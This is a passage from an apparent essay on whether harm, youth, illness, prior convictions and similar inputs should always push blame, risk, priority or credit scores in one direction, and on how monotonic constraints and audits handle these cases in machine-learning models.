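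The explanation based on vivid victims has problems too. Konis and colleagues note that people know their own identity equally well whether or not others share their fate. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a classic experiment on donations to identified victims in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no effect. Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020) found no clear effect among 779 French participants in *Is a ‘Bad Individual’ more Condemnable than Several ‘Bad Individuals’?*, but they varied the number of fraudsters rather than victims, so their experiment did not test the original claim.

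### When the harm itself is worse

People follow the norm more reliably when harm increases in severity or frequency. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, asked Americans to rate the wrongness of mild and strong versions of acts from 0 to 100. Some acts were harmful, such as throwing a small or a large rock at a farm animal, and others were "impure," such as eating a small or a large amount of flesh from a dead person. They used the same pairs of words to distinguish mild from strong versions of both kinds of act.

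In *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, Adetula, Forscher and colleagues later repeated the work in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. The table shows how much higher people rated the strong version than the mild one.

| Study | Participants | Rise for harmful acts | Rise for impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Young, first | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
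| Rottman and Young, second | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Rottman and Young, third | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Adetula and colleagues | 783 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Average wrongness ratings rose with the dose in every study, and more steeply for harm than for impurity. Adetula and colleagues reanalysed the American data with a statistical model that allowed the effect of dose to vary more between people and between acts. In this analysis, the difference between harm and impurity was no longer significant in the third study but remained clear in the three studies together. Ratings may have risen less in Africa partly because participants there already rated the mild harms at 79 and the mild impurities at 87, which left less room on the scale.

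These results do not contradict the scope-severity paradox, because only three of the sixteen harmful acts vary the number of victims, and in two of those the victims are deer or ladybirds. People may well respond correctly to a larger rock but not to a larger number of victims.

Other recent work has found that judgements respond too little to severity, but not that they reverse. Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (2025), compared someone who stole 410 cans of food in a year with someone who stole 520. Participants rated the difference in blame for this and similar pairs at 2.65, on a scale from 1 (equally blameworthy) to 7 (much more blameworthy). For equivalent amounts of good, such as donating the cans, the difference in praise was 3.33. The scale had no option for "less blameworthy", so this experiment could not have detected a reversal.

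Geiser, Silver and Small, in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, showed that the order in which people judge two cases affects how severely they punish each. They asked 1,168 people how severely to punish the comedian Louis C.K. and the film producer Harvey Weinstein for sexual misconduct, treating Weinstein's as the more serious. People who judged Louis C.K. first gave him 4.9 out of 10 and Weinstein 7.8. People who judged Weinstein first gave him 7.6 and Louis C.K. 5.5, and 17% of them gave both men the same punishment, compared with 6% of the other group. *Reluctance to Downplay*, a later article with seven experiments and 6,075 participants, attributes the pattern to people's fear that calling one wrong less bad will look like excusing it.

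### What a classifier would learn from these labels

Raters in labelling projects usually judge each case without comparing it with others, as in the dentist experiment, and a model then learns from everybody's ratings. A flexible model trained on the dentist ratings would recommend the harshest sanctions for harming one patient. It may be that no rater holds that view, since none of them compared harming one patient with harming ten.

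Enforcing the norm would not recover the missing information. If the three groups were equally large, pooling the ratings would give a score of 4.4 whether there were one, three or ten patients. The model would satisfy the weak norm because its score would not vary with the number of victims.

Better labels would help more. Raters could see both versions together and say which driver, dentist or company deserves more blame. The results of Geiser and colleagues suggest showing the milder case first and asking which is worse, because people asked which of two wrongs deserves less punishment more often call them equal. But seeing the cases side by side draws attention to their difference and may exaggerate how much it matters, so this method is safer for learning which case is worse than how much worse it is.

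The question also has to refer to the whole act. "How badly did the adviser hurt each client?" and "How much blame does the adviser deserve?" can have answers that move in opposite directions as the number of clients grows. The rating scale also needs room at the top. Nearly half of Grolleau and colleagues' participants chose the highest severity rating, and a rater who has given a 10 to a fraud of €100,000 cannot rate a fraud of €1 million any higher.

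A model trained on all kinds of moral judgements may also underestimate how steeply culpability rises with harm, because judgements of impurity hardly change with the amount of impurity. Keeping harm and impurity as separate inputs would avoid this.

### Moral luck

Suppose two drivers behave identically and each hits a cyclist. One cyclist falls on grass and spends two days in hospital, while the other falls against a kerb and spends nine. Neither driver influenced where the cyclist landed, so it seems unfair to blame one more than the other.

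Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel starts from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Yet a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement gets far more blame if somebody happens to be walking there. Nagel doubted that dropping the extra blame would solve the problem, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. Removing everything due to luck from a moral judgement might leave nothing to judge.

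Philosophers who deny that luck in outcomes affects blameworthiness can still explain why the second driver seems worse. Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how responsible they are. The second driver is responsible for more harm, seven extra days in hospital, but is no more blameworthy. Another explanation is that a worse injury is usually evidence of worse driving. That evidence adds little when the model's inputs already include the speed and what the driver was doing.

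Culpability rises with the harm caused if luck in outcomes affects blame, and stays flat if it doesn't. Neither side of this dispute thinks that causing more harm lowers blame. Weak monotonicity permits both views, so the dispute is a problem only for strict monotonicity, which requires culpability to rise.

But the weak norm does not protect a driver from bad luck either. A model trained on ordinary judgements will probably learn a rising curve, and the constraint will accept it. A developer who rejects moral luck needs a stronger condition,

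f(x, c) = f(x, c′) for all amounts of harm caused c and c′.

This amounts to removing harm caused from the model, together with any other input that reveals it, such as the hospital bill.

Punishment is a separate question from blame. David Lewis, in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), asks why the law punishes a successful murderer more than someone who tried equally hard and missed. He compares the practice to a lottery that treats two equally wicked people equally by exposing them to the same risk of the heavier sentence, even though only one receives it. Lewis was unsure whether such a lottery is just. If it is, a punishment score could rise with the harm caused while a blame score stayed the same.

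### Does a factor have to count the same way everywhere?

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels, for example, imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

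Shelly Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), objects that this conclusion follows only if a factor that makes a difference in one pair of cases makes a difference in all of them. That assumption would be reasonable if every factor added its own fixed amount to the moral total, but one factor might, for example, multiply the effect of another or cancel it.

Self-defence is a possible example. Suppose h is the harm somebody does, and

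blame = m × h,

where m is 1 in ordinary cases and 0 when the person uses only the force needed to stop a murderous attack. More harm means more blame in ordinary cases and makes no difference in self-defence. An additive model cannot represent this, and the strict norm fails as well. The weak norm holds, since m is never negative.

Kagan's argument is therefore compatible with the weak norm, but it gives reason for caution about audits. A test that compares pairs of stories makes the same comparison as Rachels. A model's correct scores on a hundred pairs about careless drivers are little evidence of how it will score stories where someone acts in self-defence or under threat.

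The weak norm fails only if m is negative somewhere, and Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) argues that moral reasons can reverse in this way. On his view, called *holism*, a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason at all, or a reason against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but Dancy says that reason disappears if I discover that you stole it from the library. His example of a complete reversal is a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If I know I have taken it, the fact that an object looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue.

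The formula for monotonicity requires a feature's effect to have the same direction for every x, meaning in every context. According to holism, we can't assume this. Holism doesn't imply that every feature reverses, and Dancy accepts that some may not. Causing gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim is a plausible example, but "gratuitous" and "unwilling" already exclude many of the contexts in which the direction might change.

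Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that holism leaves room for principles, because a principle can include its own exceptions. An example could be that pleasure always counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. A norm about harm can have exceptions in the same way, if someone can list them. Dancy doubts that such a list would ever be complete.

### Harm that prevents worse harm

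More harm can go with less blame when two cases also differ in the harm the person was trying to prevent. Suppose a driver whose brakes have failed steers into a wall to avoid a crowd and breaks her passenger's arm, while another driver scrapes a parked car for fun. The first driver does more harm but deserves less blame. If we hold fixed the harm the driver was trying to prevent, more harm does not lower blame. A driver who breaks both of her passenger's arms, when a gentler turn would have saved the crowd just as well, deserves more blame than one who breaks a single arm.

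A simple blame score could be

blame = 0.1 × max(0, h − a),

where h is the harm done and a is the harm that the driver reasonably expected to prevent. With a = 6, blame stays at zero for h = 3 and h = 5 and reaches 0.2 for h = 8. With a = 0, the same three amounts of harm give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Blame never falls as h rises. A stricter rule would count only part of a, since many people think it wrong to kill one person to save two. German criminal law, for instance, justifies an act of necessity only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it damages.

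The model has to receive the harm an act averts as a separate input from the harm it causes. In some professions, the two usually rise together. A surgeon may amputate more of a leg because the infection has spread further, and a model without the averted harm as an input would either violate the norm or rate the surgeon as culpable.

### Harm too remote to foresee

A driver knocks down a cyclist, who breaks her wrist. She dies in a hospital fire while waiting for an X-ray. She would not have been there without the accident, so in one sense the driver caused her death. Few people would blame the driver for it, and German sentencing law counts the consequences of an offence only to the extent that the offender is to blame for them.

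In this case, the driver deserves as much blame as if the cyclist had gone home with a broken wrist, so the extra harm neither raises nor lowers culpability. The norm would fail only if the fire reduced the driver's blame, and some psychological evidence once suggested that people judge this way.

In 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman described "blame blocking", in which people punish a failed attempt less if the intended victim comes to harm from an unrelated cause. Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath (2021), in *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited*, tested the effect with a story about a failed attempt to harm a rival with hazelnuts. In one version, the rival is unharmed. In the other, he dies because he is allergic to peanuts, which were in the salad by accident. A second story involved a failed electrocution and a falling beam.

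The 1,260 German participants recommended average sentences of 7.93 years when the rival survived and 8.02 years when he died. Blame blocking appeared in only one comparison. Among the 252 participants without a university education, 18.9% recommended no punishment in the beam story when the victim died, compared with 6.9% when he survived. The effect is probably small or limited to certain stories.

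Even if blame blocking were common, it would not violate a norm about harm *caused*. The runner causes no harm in either version, and only the victim's fate changes. But a data set that records only the victim's fate would show a violation. The harm column should therefore leave out harm with an independent cause, and the model needs a separate input for whether the agent could have foreseen the remaining harm.

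### Harm that falls on the offender

German courts sometimes punish an offender less because the harm was greater. Under section 60 of the Criminal Code, courts must waive punishment if the offender has suffered such serious consequences from the act that a penalty would be obviously inappropriate. The rule does not apply if the offence warrants more than a year in prison. Ziemann (2018), in *When Crime Punishes Itself*, reports that courts used it in 226 cases in 2016. Many such cases involve offenders who were badly injured or lost a spouse or child through their own act.

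Suppose a careless driver injures a child. Let h be the severity of the child's injury and s the driver's own loss, both from 0 to 5. An invented sentencing rule gives max(0, 2h − 3s) months in prison:

| Victim | Injury (h) | Driver's own loss (s) | Sentence in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's child | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A stranger's child | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| The driver's own child | 2 | 1 | 1 |
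| The driver's own child | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the victim is the driver's own child, the sentence gets lighter as the injury gets worse. A model given only h and the family relationship would violate the norm here, and a constraint would force it to assign the bereaved parent a sentence at least as severe as that of a parent whose child was slightly injured. If the model is also given s, the last two rows differ in two inputs, so they don't violate the norm.

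The second feature is real, because it can vary while the injury stays the same, as it does between the second and fourth rows. But among parents who have injured their own children, h and s nearly always rise together, so the norm is safe in these cases mainly because it almost never applies.

For a blame score, there may be no counterexample. A court that applies section 60 still finds the offender guilty but imposes no punishment. Losing a child does not make the parents' conduct any less careless. A developer who trained a blame model on the sentences courts impose would teach it that killing one's own child is nearly blameless. The *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1937) contains a similar rule, but it also allows the authorities to refrain from prosecuting the offender or bringing them to court. Some Swiss cases may therefore never produce a verdict to train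 a model on.

Lawyers disagree about why section 60 is justified, and the reason affects which input a model needs. In one tradition, the justification is that the offender has already suffered a "natural punishment", an idea Ziemann traces to Hobbes and Kant. The model would then need to know how much the offender suffered. The legal scholar Xanthi Bassakou called this view an archaic form of retribution and proposed looking instead at whether the offender has learned from the event. Suffering would then matter only as evidence of learning.

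### Harm that somebody deserves or accepts

In all of these cases, a second feature explains the lower score, but deserved harm is a harder case. Retributivists believe that justice requires wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their crimes. Suppose a murderer deserves fifteen years in prison. One judge sentences him to two years and another to ten. The second judge does him more harm, but a retributivist will blame the first judge more, for being too lenient.

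Nothing else about the crime, the murderer or the judges' motives has to differ. The gap between the sentence and what the murderer deserves changes only because the harm changes, so the harm can't increase while that gap stays fixed. If retributivism is right, the norm fails here, at least until the sentence reaches fifteen years. Retributivism is controversial, though. Ziemann discusses the philosopher Leo Zaibert, who sees value in deserved punishment but often more value in refraining from it.

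Consent can have a similar effect. A tattooist who stops halfway to spare a customer pain causes less pain than one who finishes the design, but the customer may reasonably complain. Saying that chosen pain isn't harm resolves the case, but it narrows "harm" from any setback or injury to a wrongful one, and whoever fills in the data has to apply the narrower meaning.

### A more careful norm

Adding enough exceptions makes any norm true but useless. The norm should therefore hold a feature fixed only if that feature matters in its own right and a developer can name it before seeing the model's scores. Prevented harm, foreseeability, consent and desert meet both conditions. Even with these exceptions, the norm still forbids many judgments, such as blaming a fraudster less for cheating thirty people than for cheating three in the same way.

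The most defensible norm for a blame score is probably that, if everything else that bears on the agent's blame stays the same, the score must never fall when there is more undeserved and unconsented harm to others that the agent intended, knowingly or carelessly risked, or foreseeably caused. Formally, f(x, i, r, c) must be non-decreasing in i, r and c, where i, r and c are the amounts of harm intended, risked and caused, and x is the other inputs. The score may stay the same when harm increases, so people who reject moral luck can accept the norm. It covers only harm to others, and it does not extend to punishment unless the offender's own loss is among the inputs.

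Applying it requires more inputs than a single measure of harm:

| Input | Cases that a model could not otherwise tell apart |
|---|---|
| Harm intended, risked and caused, recorded separately | The runner with the hazelnuts and the careful driver whose tyre burst |
| What the agent knew or should have known | A cyclist who dies of her injuries and one who dies in a hospital fire |
| Harm that the agent reasonably expected to prevent | Steering into a wall to save a crowd and doing so for fun |
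| What it would have cost to avoid the harm | The dentist with one patient and the dentist with ten |
| Whether the victim deserved or agreed to the harm | A tattoo and an assault with a needle |
| The offender's own loss, for punishment only | A driver who kills a stranger's child and one who kills their own |

Somebody has to make a moral judgement to supply most of these inputs before the model can use them. Deciding whether a driver "should have known" that the road was icy is already a large part of deciding whether the driver is to blame. Dancy's doubt also remains, because a feature that nobody thought to list could still reverse the direction of the effect in some unusual case. Ordinary data sets are much further from meeting the requirements. The COMPAS records, for example, contain charges and past convictions but not what a defendant foresaw, hoped to prevent or lost.

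## When does the right direction depend on what the score is for?

Even a complete set of inputs would leave some directions unsettled, because the same fact about a person can rightly raise one score and lower another. Youth is the clearest example, since teenagers and people in their early twenties tend to be more impulsive than older adults, follow their friends more easily and have less to lose. These traits make an offence less blameworthy but another offence more likely. A norm that youth never raises the score is therefore right for blame but wrong for predicted reoffending. This claim is more modest than Dancy's, since youth can still move each score in the same direction in every case.

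### Youth lowers blame and raises risk

American law mostly treats youth as a reason for leniency. The U.S. Supreme Court has barred the death penalty and mandatory life sentences without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. Michigan's supreme court has since struck down such mandatory life sentences for people aged 19 and 20, because it saw no meaningful difference in culpability between them and 18-year-olds (State Bar of Michigan, 2025). In 2024, the U.S. Sentencing Commission amended the federal sentencing guidelines to allow a lower sentence based on a defendant's youth at the time of the current offence or an earlier one. The Commission's *2025 simplification summary chart* (2025) shows that the guidelines have since dropped all provisions of this type, but courts may still consider the same facts.

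Risk scores move in the opposite direction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) studied the COMPAS score for violent reoffending in 4,020 cases from Broward County. The formula is secret, so they measured how much of the variation in scores different facts about the defendants could explain.

| Facts used | Share of variation explained |
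|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior imprisonment | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All of these | 72% |

Age alone explained 27% of the variation in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind. These figures describe differences between defendants, so they don't mean that age makes up 57% of any one person's score. Some of the effect may come from inputs that vary with age, such as employment, which Stevenson and Slobogin could not observe. They reply that young people get much higher scores either way. They also report that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, but this ratio means little because they had added five points to every score to make it positive, and adding ten would have produced a smaller ratio.

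Other tools have public weights. On Virginia's form for fraud and theft, an 18-year-old gets 21 more points than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15.

### When a judge reads risk as blame

Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the danger with two imaginary defendants. James is 18 and charged with possessing marijuana. He has another such charge pending and has missed one court date. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. The two could easily get the same score for violence, James mostly because of his age and Carl because of what he has done.

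The label "high risk of violence" sounds like a judgement of character. A judge who doesn't know that James's youth produced the label might reduce his sentence a little for his youth, then increase it because the label suggests a bad character. His age would then count both for and against him in the same judgement of blame. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that youth may lower blame and raise risk, but they argue that it can never raise blame. They recommend telling the judge the three factors that contributed most to each score.

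Their evidence that judges confuse the two consists of court opinions and legal scholarship, not a test of judges. There is a partial test from Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared how sentences changed for younger and older defendants, using offences without a risk score as a control.

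| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges therefore imposed only about a quarter of the increase that following the scores would have produced. They apparently kept treating youth as a reason for leniency, even when the score was high. The study cannot show whether the increase they did impose came from knowingly giving weight to risk or from mistaking risk for bad character. Its figures also do not show that young defendants received longer sentences than older ones, although *Young and Dangerous*, a law review comment, reads a later draft that way. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall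 but lengthened sentences for the young.

If a court cares about both blame and risk, a single score for the sentence has no natural direction in age. Here are invented scores for two people who committed the same offence:

| Age | Blame | Risk | Half blame, half risk | 70% blame, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The younger person gets the higher combined score unless blame has a weight of at least 60%. A developer who constrains the combined score in either direction is making sentencing policy.

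### Intellectual disability

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The Court said that such people are less able to learn from experience, reason logically and control their impulses, which makes them less culpable but does not excuse the crime. It also warned that evidence of disability is a "two-edged sword", because it can persuade a jury that the defendant will be dangerous in the future.

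The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in 1989 in the case of Johnny Penry, a Texas prisoner. The jury had to answer a fixed set of questions, including one about future danger, and nobody told it to consider how Penry's disability and childhood abuse affected his culpability. The Court later said in *Brewer v. Quarterman* that this evidence reduced his blameworthiness even as it indicated a probability of future danger. Because the questions gave the jury no proper way to weigh the first effect, it could easily count only the second. A court that receives a risk score but no measure of blame is in a similar position.

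Intellectual disability may not predict reoffending the way youth does. In *Atkins*, the Court saw no evidence that people with intellectual disabilities commit more crimes than others. If the Court was right, a model trained on actual reoffending should show little or no effect of disability. A model trained on juries' findings of dangerousness could still give disabled people higher risk scores, because juries tend to believe they are more dangerous.

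The Court solved this by exempting these defendants from execution altogether, so no amount of supposed danger can outweigh the disability. Courts must still decide who qualifies. In 2014, the Court rejected a strict cutoff at an IQ of 70 because test scores contain measurement error. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court has still not decided how to combine several scores. It took up that question in *Hamm v. Smith* but dismissed the case in 2026 without answering it.

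Joseph Smith's five IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The lowest could mean a true IQ of 69 once a court allows for an error of three points. The average is 74.6, with an error of about 1.3 points if the errors in the five tests are independent. A court that relied on the lowest score would examine how well Smith copes with daily life, while a court that relied on the average might not. Both rules are monotonic, since a higher result on any test can never lower the combined figure, so requiring monotonicity doesn't settle which to use.

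A model can also have the right direction for a disability or illness and still count it against the defendant through another input. In *Huckaby v. Florida*, which Stevenson and Slobogin discuss, the trial court accepted that serious mental illness reduced the defendant's blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the murder was gruesome. Florida's supreme court reversed the sentence because the record indicated that the gruesomeness was a direct result of the illness. A blame model with separate inputs for illness and gruesomeness could satisfy the norm that illness never raises blame, yet still repeat the trial court's mistake by raising blame for gruesomeness that the illness caused.

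### The sickest first, up to a point

Wang and Gupta cite an American policy of giving sicker patients a higher score for a transplant. The usual score for livers, called MELD, uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within three months without a new liver. It runs from 6 to 40, and a higher score means higher priority. But some patients become so ill that they would probably die even with a transplant. If one of them received the liver, another patient whom it could have saved would die.

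The direction can therefore reverse within a single priority score, as in this invented example. The figures are expected months of life over the next five years.

| Severity of illness | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 46 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Both survival columns fall steadily as the illness gets worse. The gain is the difference between them, so it rises as long as survival without a transplant falls faster than survival with one. Between levels 4 and 5, survival with a transplant falls faster, so the gain drops.

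Health systems handle the reversal in different ways. MELD never ranks patients lower for being sicker, but doctors take patients off the list when they become too ill for the operation, so the norm holds among those who remain. In 2018, the United Kingdom began ranking most non-urgent adult liver patients by their predicted survival with a transplant minus their predicted survival without one. In 2023, the United States adopted a score for allocating lungs that gave 25% of its weight to urgency, 25% to expected survival after the transplant, and the rest to factors such as access and how hard a patient is to match.

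People who accept all the medical predictions can still disagree about which system is best. Those who think the worst-off have the strongest claim will rank patients by urgency and exclude only hopeless cases, while those who want to save the most years of life will rank patients by how many years each would gain.

The lung surgery model that Chen and Zhang trained is ambiguous in the same way. They required coughing blood to count at least as much as an ordinary cough, and suggested that doctors might use such a model to decide whose operation comes first. But the model predicts death within a year *after* surgery, so a high score might mean that the patient is in urgent need or that the operation will probably not help. The constraint makes the prediction more plausible, but it doesn't determine whether a high score should move a patient up or down the list.

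### Prior convictions

Stevenson and Slobogin treat criminal history as an easy case, since repeated crime suggests both higher risk and greater culpability. Whether it suggests higher risk is mostly a factual matter, although arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether it suggests greater culpability, and one of them would treat it as reducing culpability. The table gives invented sentences, in months, for the same new offence.

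| View | No prior convictions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past crimes are irrelevant | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First offenders get a discount that runs out | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Repeat offenders deserve more | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Repeat offenders deserve less | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

George Fletcher argued against longer sentences for repeat offenders. An offender who has served a sentence has already been punished for that crime, and a longer sentence next time punishes it again. Defenders of longer sentences reply that they are punishing only the new offence, which is worse because of the earlier one. They then have to explain what makes it worse, since the victim of a second burglary loses no more than the victim of a first.

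Andrew von Hirsch defended the discount for first offenders on the grounds that everyone is fallible, so a first lapse deserves some sympathy. The excuse weakens with each repeat offence. Once the discount is gone, further convictions do not affect the sentence, which never exceeds what the offence itself deserves. His view explains why courts are lenient with first offenders without permitting very long sentences for petty thieves with long records.

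Youngjae Lee responds to Fletcher's challenge. He argues that a conviction puts people on notice that something in their lives, perhaps drinking or the company they keep, leads them to crime, and that they then have a duty to change it. A repeat offender has failed in that duty as well as committed a new crime. This argument is weaker for people who could not realistically have changed their circumstances.

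Christopher Lewis, in *The Paradox of Recidivism* (2021), builds on that weakness. In the United States, a criminal record makes it harder to find work and housing, and therefore harder to live within the law. Lewis argues that failing at something harder is less blameworthy, so repeat offenders should get shorter sentences, all else equal. One objection is that each new crime would bring a lighter sentence than the last. The conclusion would also lose its support if the country treated people with convictions better.

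The first three views are compatible with a weak norm that more convictions never lower the sentence, and only Lewis's view conflicts with it. But as with luck in outcomes, the weak norm is not enough for a developer who agrees with Fletcher. That developer would have to remove convictions from the inputs, along with anything that reveals them.

### Which of the proposed norms hold for every purpose?

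Wang and Gupta present their norms as what many societies expect. Chen and Zhang go further and defend constraints on a model of reoffending partly on the grounds that punishment should be fair. They leave age unconstrained in their COMPAS model, which is sensible for a prediction. But if a court used the same model to set sentences, those sentences could easily violate Wang and Gupta's norm that a juvenile should not get a heavier penalty than an adult for the same crime.

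| Norm | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parking illegally for longer, or speeding by more, never lowers the fine | Settled | Blame and deterrence both support it |
| The patient who has waited longer goes first, if the patients are otherwise alike | Settled as a tie-breaker | It costs no medical benefit |
| A recent offence counts at least as much as an old one | Largely settled | Prediction and forgiveness usually agree |
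| A juvenile never gets a heavier penalty than an adult for the same crime | Depends on purpose | It holds for blame and reverses for risk |
| A sicker patient never gets lower priority | Depends on purpose | It holds for urgency and can reverse for expected gain |
| More past charges never lower the score | Depends on purpose | Charges can help to predict crime, but they do not prove guilt |
| A past felony counts at least as much as a past misdemeanour | Depends on purpose | For risk, it is a factual claim; for blame, it matters only if past crimes do |
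| A first offender never gets a heavier penalty than a repeat offender | Disputed | Lewis rejects it, and the others disagree about why it holds |

The juvenile norm also affects how to count a defendant's record. Chen and Zhang require that predicted risk never fall as juvenile charges increase. For blame, the Sentencing Commission's 2024 amendment suggested giving some earlier offences less weight because the defendant was young at the time. A model that scores blame would therefore need the defendant's age at each past offence as well as the number of offences.

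### Building a norm that changes direction

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each purpose. A blame model's score could be constrained never to fall as age rises towards adulthood, and the model could take min(age, 25) as input instead of age so that later birthdays make no difference. The cutoff of 25 is a choice, as the Michigan ruling shows. A risk model could have no constraint on age, or the opposite one. For transplants, one model can predict survival without the organ and another survival with it, with both predictions constrained to fall as the illness gets worse. The difference between them has no constraint of its own, so it can rise and fall. Somebody may still use a score for the wrong purpose, so its name and documentation should state what it measures.

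When one model has to serve several contexts, its developer can make the direction conditional. Let c be the context and let s(c) be 1 where the input z should raise the score, −1 where it should lower it and 0 where it should have no effect. The model computes

f(x, c, s(c) × z)

and must be non-decreasing in the last input. Any of the monotonic architectures can do this, with x and c left free. For example, z could be the number of years by which a defendant is under 25, with s = 1 for a bail hearing about risk and s = −1 for a judgement of blame. The American credit rule on older applicants is conditional in a similar way, since it applies only from the age of 62. The guarantee holds only within each context, and a clerk who enters the wrong context reverses the norm for that case.

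A third possibility is a *single-peaked* constraint, which requires the score to rise up to some point m and fall after it. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues include constraints of this kind among those they enforce in lattices. Other monotonic architectures can do the same if the developer splits the input in two:

f(x, min(z, m), max(0, z − m)),

where f never falls in the second input and never rises in the third. Below m, only the second input changes as z increases, so the score cannot fall. Above m, only the third changes, so the score cannot rise. The peak may differ between patients, as long as m depends only on x.

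Choosing m is the hard part. If training can place the peak anywhere, it may put it at the lowest severity, and the model will rank the healthiest patients first without breaking the constraint. The data near the top of the scale are also poor, because doctors rarely transplant patients they consider too ill, so nobody learns how many would have survived. Doctors should therefore set a range for the peak in advance. A model of expected gain may be safer because it makes the reason for the reversal explicit.

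The developer can also impose no direction. This makes sense when the direction is a factual question and the data are good enough to determine it, as with how reoffending varies with age in a large sample. But omitting the constraint does not make a model neutral in a moral dispute. An unconstrained model trained on American sentencing decisions would probably learn to recommend harsher sentences for repeat offenders, because American courts usually impose them, regardless of Fletcher's and Lewis's objections.

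## When should the norm be enforced, and when audited?

If a model trained without the constraint already orders every pair of cases as the norm requires, enforcing the norm changes nothing. The choice between enforcement and auditing matters only for people whom a constrained and an unconstrained model would treat differently. For them, the data conflict with the norm, and the developer has to decide which to trust.

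### The case for a constraint

A constraint covers every combination of inputs, while an audit of a large model covers only the cases the auditor samples. The constraint also still applies when the data change. The tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a toolkit for explaining models, notes that companies commonly use a model in a different region from where they trained it. Suppose borrowers with long credit histories and several recent late payments are rare in the first region and common in the second. An audit based on the first region's borrowers would hardly have tested the model on such cases, but the constraint covers them anyway. The constraint also still holds after retraining, whereas an audit has to be repeated. However, the constraint guarantees only the direction in which predictions change, so the predicted default rates in the new region may all be wrong even if no pair of borrowers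 breaks the norm.

A monotonic model is also easier to explain. Lenders have to tell applicants why they were rejected. An applicant who hears "too many late payments" will assume that fewer could not have lowered their chances, but in an unconstrained model that may be false. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of home-equity loans that a loan officer could explain. One of its inputs is an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk, where higher is better. Everyone with an estimate starts at −1.094 risk points. The model adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, then another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if below 71 and another 0.782 if below 64.

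| Outside estimate | Risk points |
|---|---|
| 81 or more | −1.094 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 71–75 | 0.269 |
| 64–70 | 1.017 |
| Below 64 | 1.799 |

Training may set the four additions to any values except negative ones, so a better estimate can never add risk.

A monotonic model can still give unhelpful explanations. Chen, Lin and colleagues criticize credit-score notices that list low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a risk. A fully monotonic model could produce both messages, since they concern different inputs. The customer wants to know how opening an account would affect their score. Opening one adds risk by lowering the average age of their accounts and raising the number opened in the past year, but it may later reduce risk by giving them one more account in good standing. A norm about each input separately doesn't determine which effect is larger.

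### The case for an audit

A violation of monotonicity is often a clue to how the data were produced. A pneumonia model rated asthma patients as safer because doctors had given them special treatment. Imposing a constraint from the start would have removed the odd pattern that led researchers to look for this explanation.

A constraint can hide bias like that in Wang and Gupta's example, where recruiters mark down older applicants. In a hypothetical version of the example, the data contain the same number of applicants at each level of experience, and the constrained model pools the scores that are in the wrong order.

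| Years of experience | Fair score | Recruiters' average | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 75 | 75 | 66.7 |
| 25 | 80 | 70 | 66.7 |
| 35 | 82 | 55 | 66.7 |

The constrained curve looks reasonable, so nobody has a reason to ask about the recruiters. But the most experienced applicants still score 15 points too low. Applicants with 15 years' experience, whom the recruiters scored fairly, lose 8 points because the model spreads the discrimination over everyone in the pool.

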